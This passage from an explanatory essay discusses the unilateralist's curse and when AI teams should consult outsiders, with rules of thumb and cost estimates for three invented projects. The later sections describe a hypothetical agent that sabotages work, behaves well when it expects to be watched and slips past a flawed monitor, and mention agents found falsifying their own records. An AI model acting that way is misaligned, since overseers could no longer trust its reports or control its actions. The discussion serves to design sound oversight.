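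Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. First, teams can share their data and reasoning. This may not be possible if the teams don't know of each other or if the information is dangerous, and they may still disagree after sharing it.

A team can also discount its own estimate, assuming that it is the most optimistic of the group. In one version of the model, a lone team should go ahead if the step looks at all beneficial. If four teams could take the step, each should go ahead only if the benefit looks at least as large as the typical error in its estimate.

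The third remedy is to hand the decision to somebody else, such as an existing institution, or to put it to a majority vote. If the five teams vote and their errors are independent, the majority approves the harmful step less than 1% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues note that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the curse, though few people would accept it. American microbiologists used this kind of remedy in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources) until a conference at Asilomar could agree on safety guidelines.

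*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that sensible people would already allow for the curse. A researcher deciding whether to publish should realise that her choice matters only if everyone else has stayed silent, perhaps for good reason. In one example, 15 researchers each judge correctly 75% of the time, and those who favour publishing should do so only about 15% of the time. It is hard to imagine real researchers choosing at random like this, and the paper concludes that a vote works much better.

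The main objection to a rule of conformity is that much historical progress came from people who ignored the majority. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the rule might not have made history better, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes this as a reason to reject it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest, however, that people may remember the successes better than the failures, such as a landowner's release of rabbits in Australia in 1859. They add that people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons, in which case the curse partly corrected for that obedience.

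This objection is stronger against obeying other people than against consulting them, because a researcher can consult others, find all their objections weak, and publish anyway.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that institutions often make the curse harmless. For example, a chemist with a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite possible side effects, because later trials should catch them. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI falls into all three categories.

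The curse also works in reverse. Suppose a company asks five outsiders about each project and drops it if any of them objects. If each outsider independently objects to 10% of safe projects, the company will drop 41% of its safe projects. It should ask all five for their reasons without giving each one a veto.

### Seven rules of thumb

A team that doesn't trust its numbers can use these rules instead. Each of them sometimes gives bad advice.

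1. Ask before taking a step that can't be undone, because afterwards advice can only limit the damage. This matters less if the secret is already out. Nonlinear, a charity incubator that has summarised writing on information hazards, suggests considering how much effect the information could have and how soon others will learn it anyway. If ten groups have published a method, a month's silence from the eleventh achieves little.

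2. Ask earlier if the people deciding would gain from a favourable answer. People who want a particular result tend to build a model that gives it, often without noticing. But outsiders have interests too. Nonlinear's summary mentions the temptation for biosecurity researchers to point to particular risks to justify their existence.

3. Ask earlier if the design is new, since past experience is then a poor guide. Teams can apply this rule to the wrong thing, though. A familiar model that has just received the password to a company's servers may be far more dangerous than a new design that barely works.

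4. Start with the question that reveals the least. A team can always explain more later, but it can't make an adviser forget. In an emergency this wastes time. If an agent is loose on the internet, the team should tell a trusted expert everything she needs to know.

5. Decide beforehand which findings would change the plan. If none would, a is zero and the review is only for show. The list shouldn't limit what the team pays attention to, because the worst finding may be one that nobody thought of. The Hugging Face investigators hadn't expected to find agents falsifying their own records.

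6. When someone says that a catastrophic risk is tiny, ask for a second argument. Another signature under the first one adds much less. This is a waste of effort when little is at stake, such as a one-in-a-million chance of a house fire. It also adds little if the estimated risk is already 10%, when the team should work on reducing it.

7. If other teams could have taken the same step and haven't, try to find out why. They may know about a danger. They may also never have thought of it, or be waiting for a better time to launch a product. Asking a competitor directly could reveal the idea and start a race, so it's better to ask an outsider who knows several teams.

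### Verdicts on the three projects

The three invented projects can now go through the same sum, again with invented numbers.

| | Customer service firm | University group | Leading company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| q, serious problem missed | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| d, outsiders find it | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| a, someone acts in time | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| L, average loss | $50,000 | $50 million | $500 million |
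| Expected benefit | $675 | $1 million | $40 million |
| Expected cost | $10,000 | $0.14 million | $16 million |
| Verdict | Don't consult | Consult before publishing | Consult before granting access |

The **customer service firm** would pay $10,000 for a review worth $675. Its estimates would have to be off by a factor of about 15 to justify the review. The firm can also switch the chatbot off at any time. It should cap daily refunds and spend the rest of the money on something else.

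The **university group** should consult one adviser if its routine checks confirm the jump in hacking ability. Most of the expected cost of consulting comes from a 5% chance that the adviser leaks the method. The adviser's time and a small risk of losing credit for the discovery add only about $13,000. The four researchers would bear almost none of the $50 million loss, so they have a private incentive to publish quickly. Three of the rules apply to them because publication is irreversible, the method is new, and they want the credit.

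They should decide now what would make them hold the method back, for instance if it also makes a second, unrelated model much better at hacking. They should then wait for the adviser's answer, even if it takes longer than six weeks. If she sees no problem, they can publish. If she is worried, they can publish the results on ordinary programming and hold back the method and the weights while they get a second opinion.

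The **leading company** should bring in outsiders before its agent gets access to the training computers. The expected cost of $16 million consists of $1 million for the review, $10 million for a month's delay, and $5 million for a 1% chance of a leak that does $500 million of harm. The review is worthwhile for society if the company has more than a 32% chance of acting on a finding in time. But if the company would bear only a quarter of the loss, its own benefit is $10 million, and its finance department might refuse. The board should overrule the department, because most of the possible damage would fall on people who have no say in the decision.

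The company may reply that the risk is one in a million, because the agent sabotages its work once in a thousand runs and a better monitor would miss one attempt in a thousand. Multiplying these numbers is valid only if the two failures are independent. This agent sometimes remarks that a task looks like a test, so it might behave well when it expects someone to be watching and misbehave where the monitor would miss it. The outsiders should look for cases in which the agent sabotages its work and the monitor fails to catch it.

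The monitor has already missed two of ten planted violations, so the company should repair it before the outsiders arrive, or they will spend their first week on a known problem. The company should also agree that the agent gets no access if the outsiders can get more than one violation in ten past the repaired monitor. Even if they find nothing, the chance of a serious flaw falls only from 20% to about 11%. The company should therefore increase the agent's access in steps, as Plaga proposed for the collider. The agent could first read the training computers' logs, then make changes that a person approves, and work there unsupervised only after several weeks without a missed alert.
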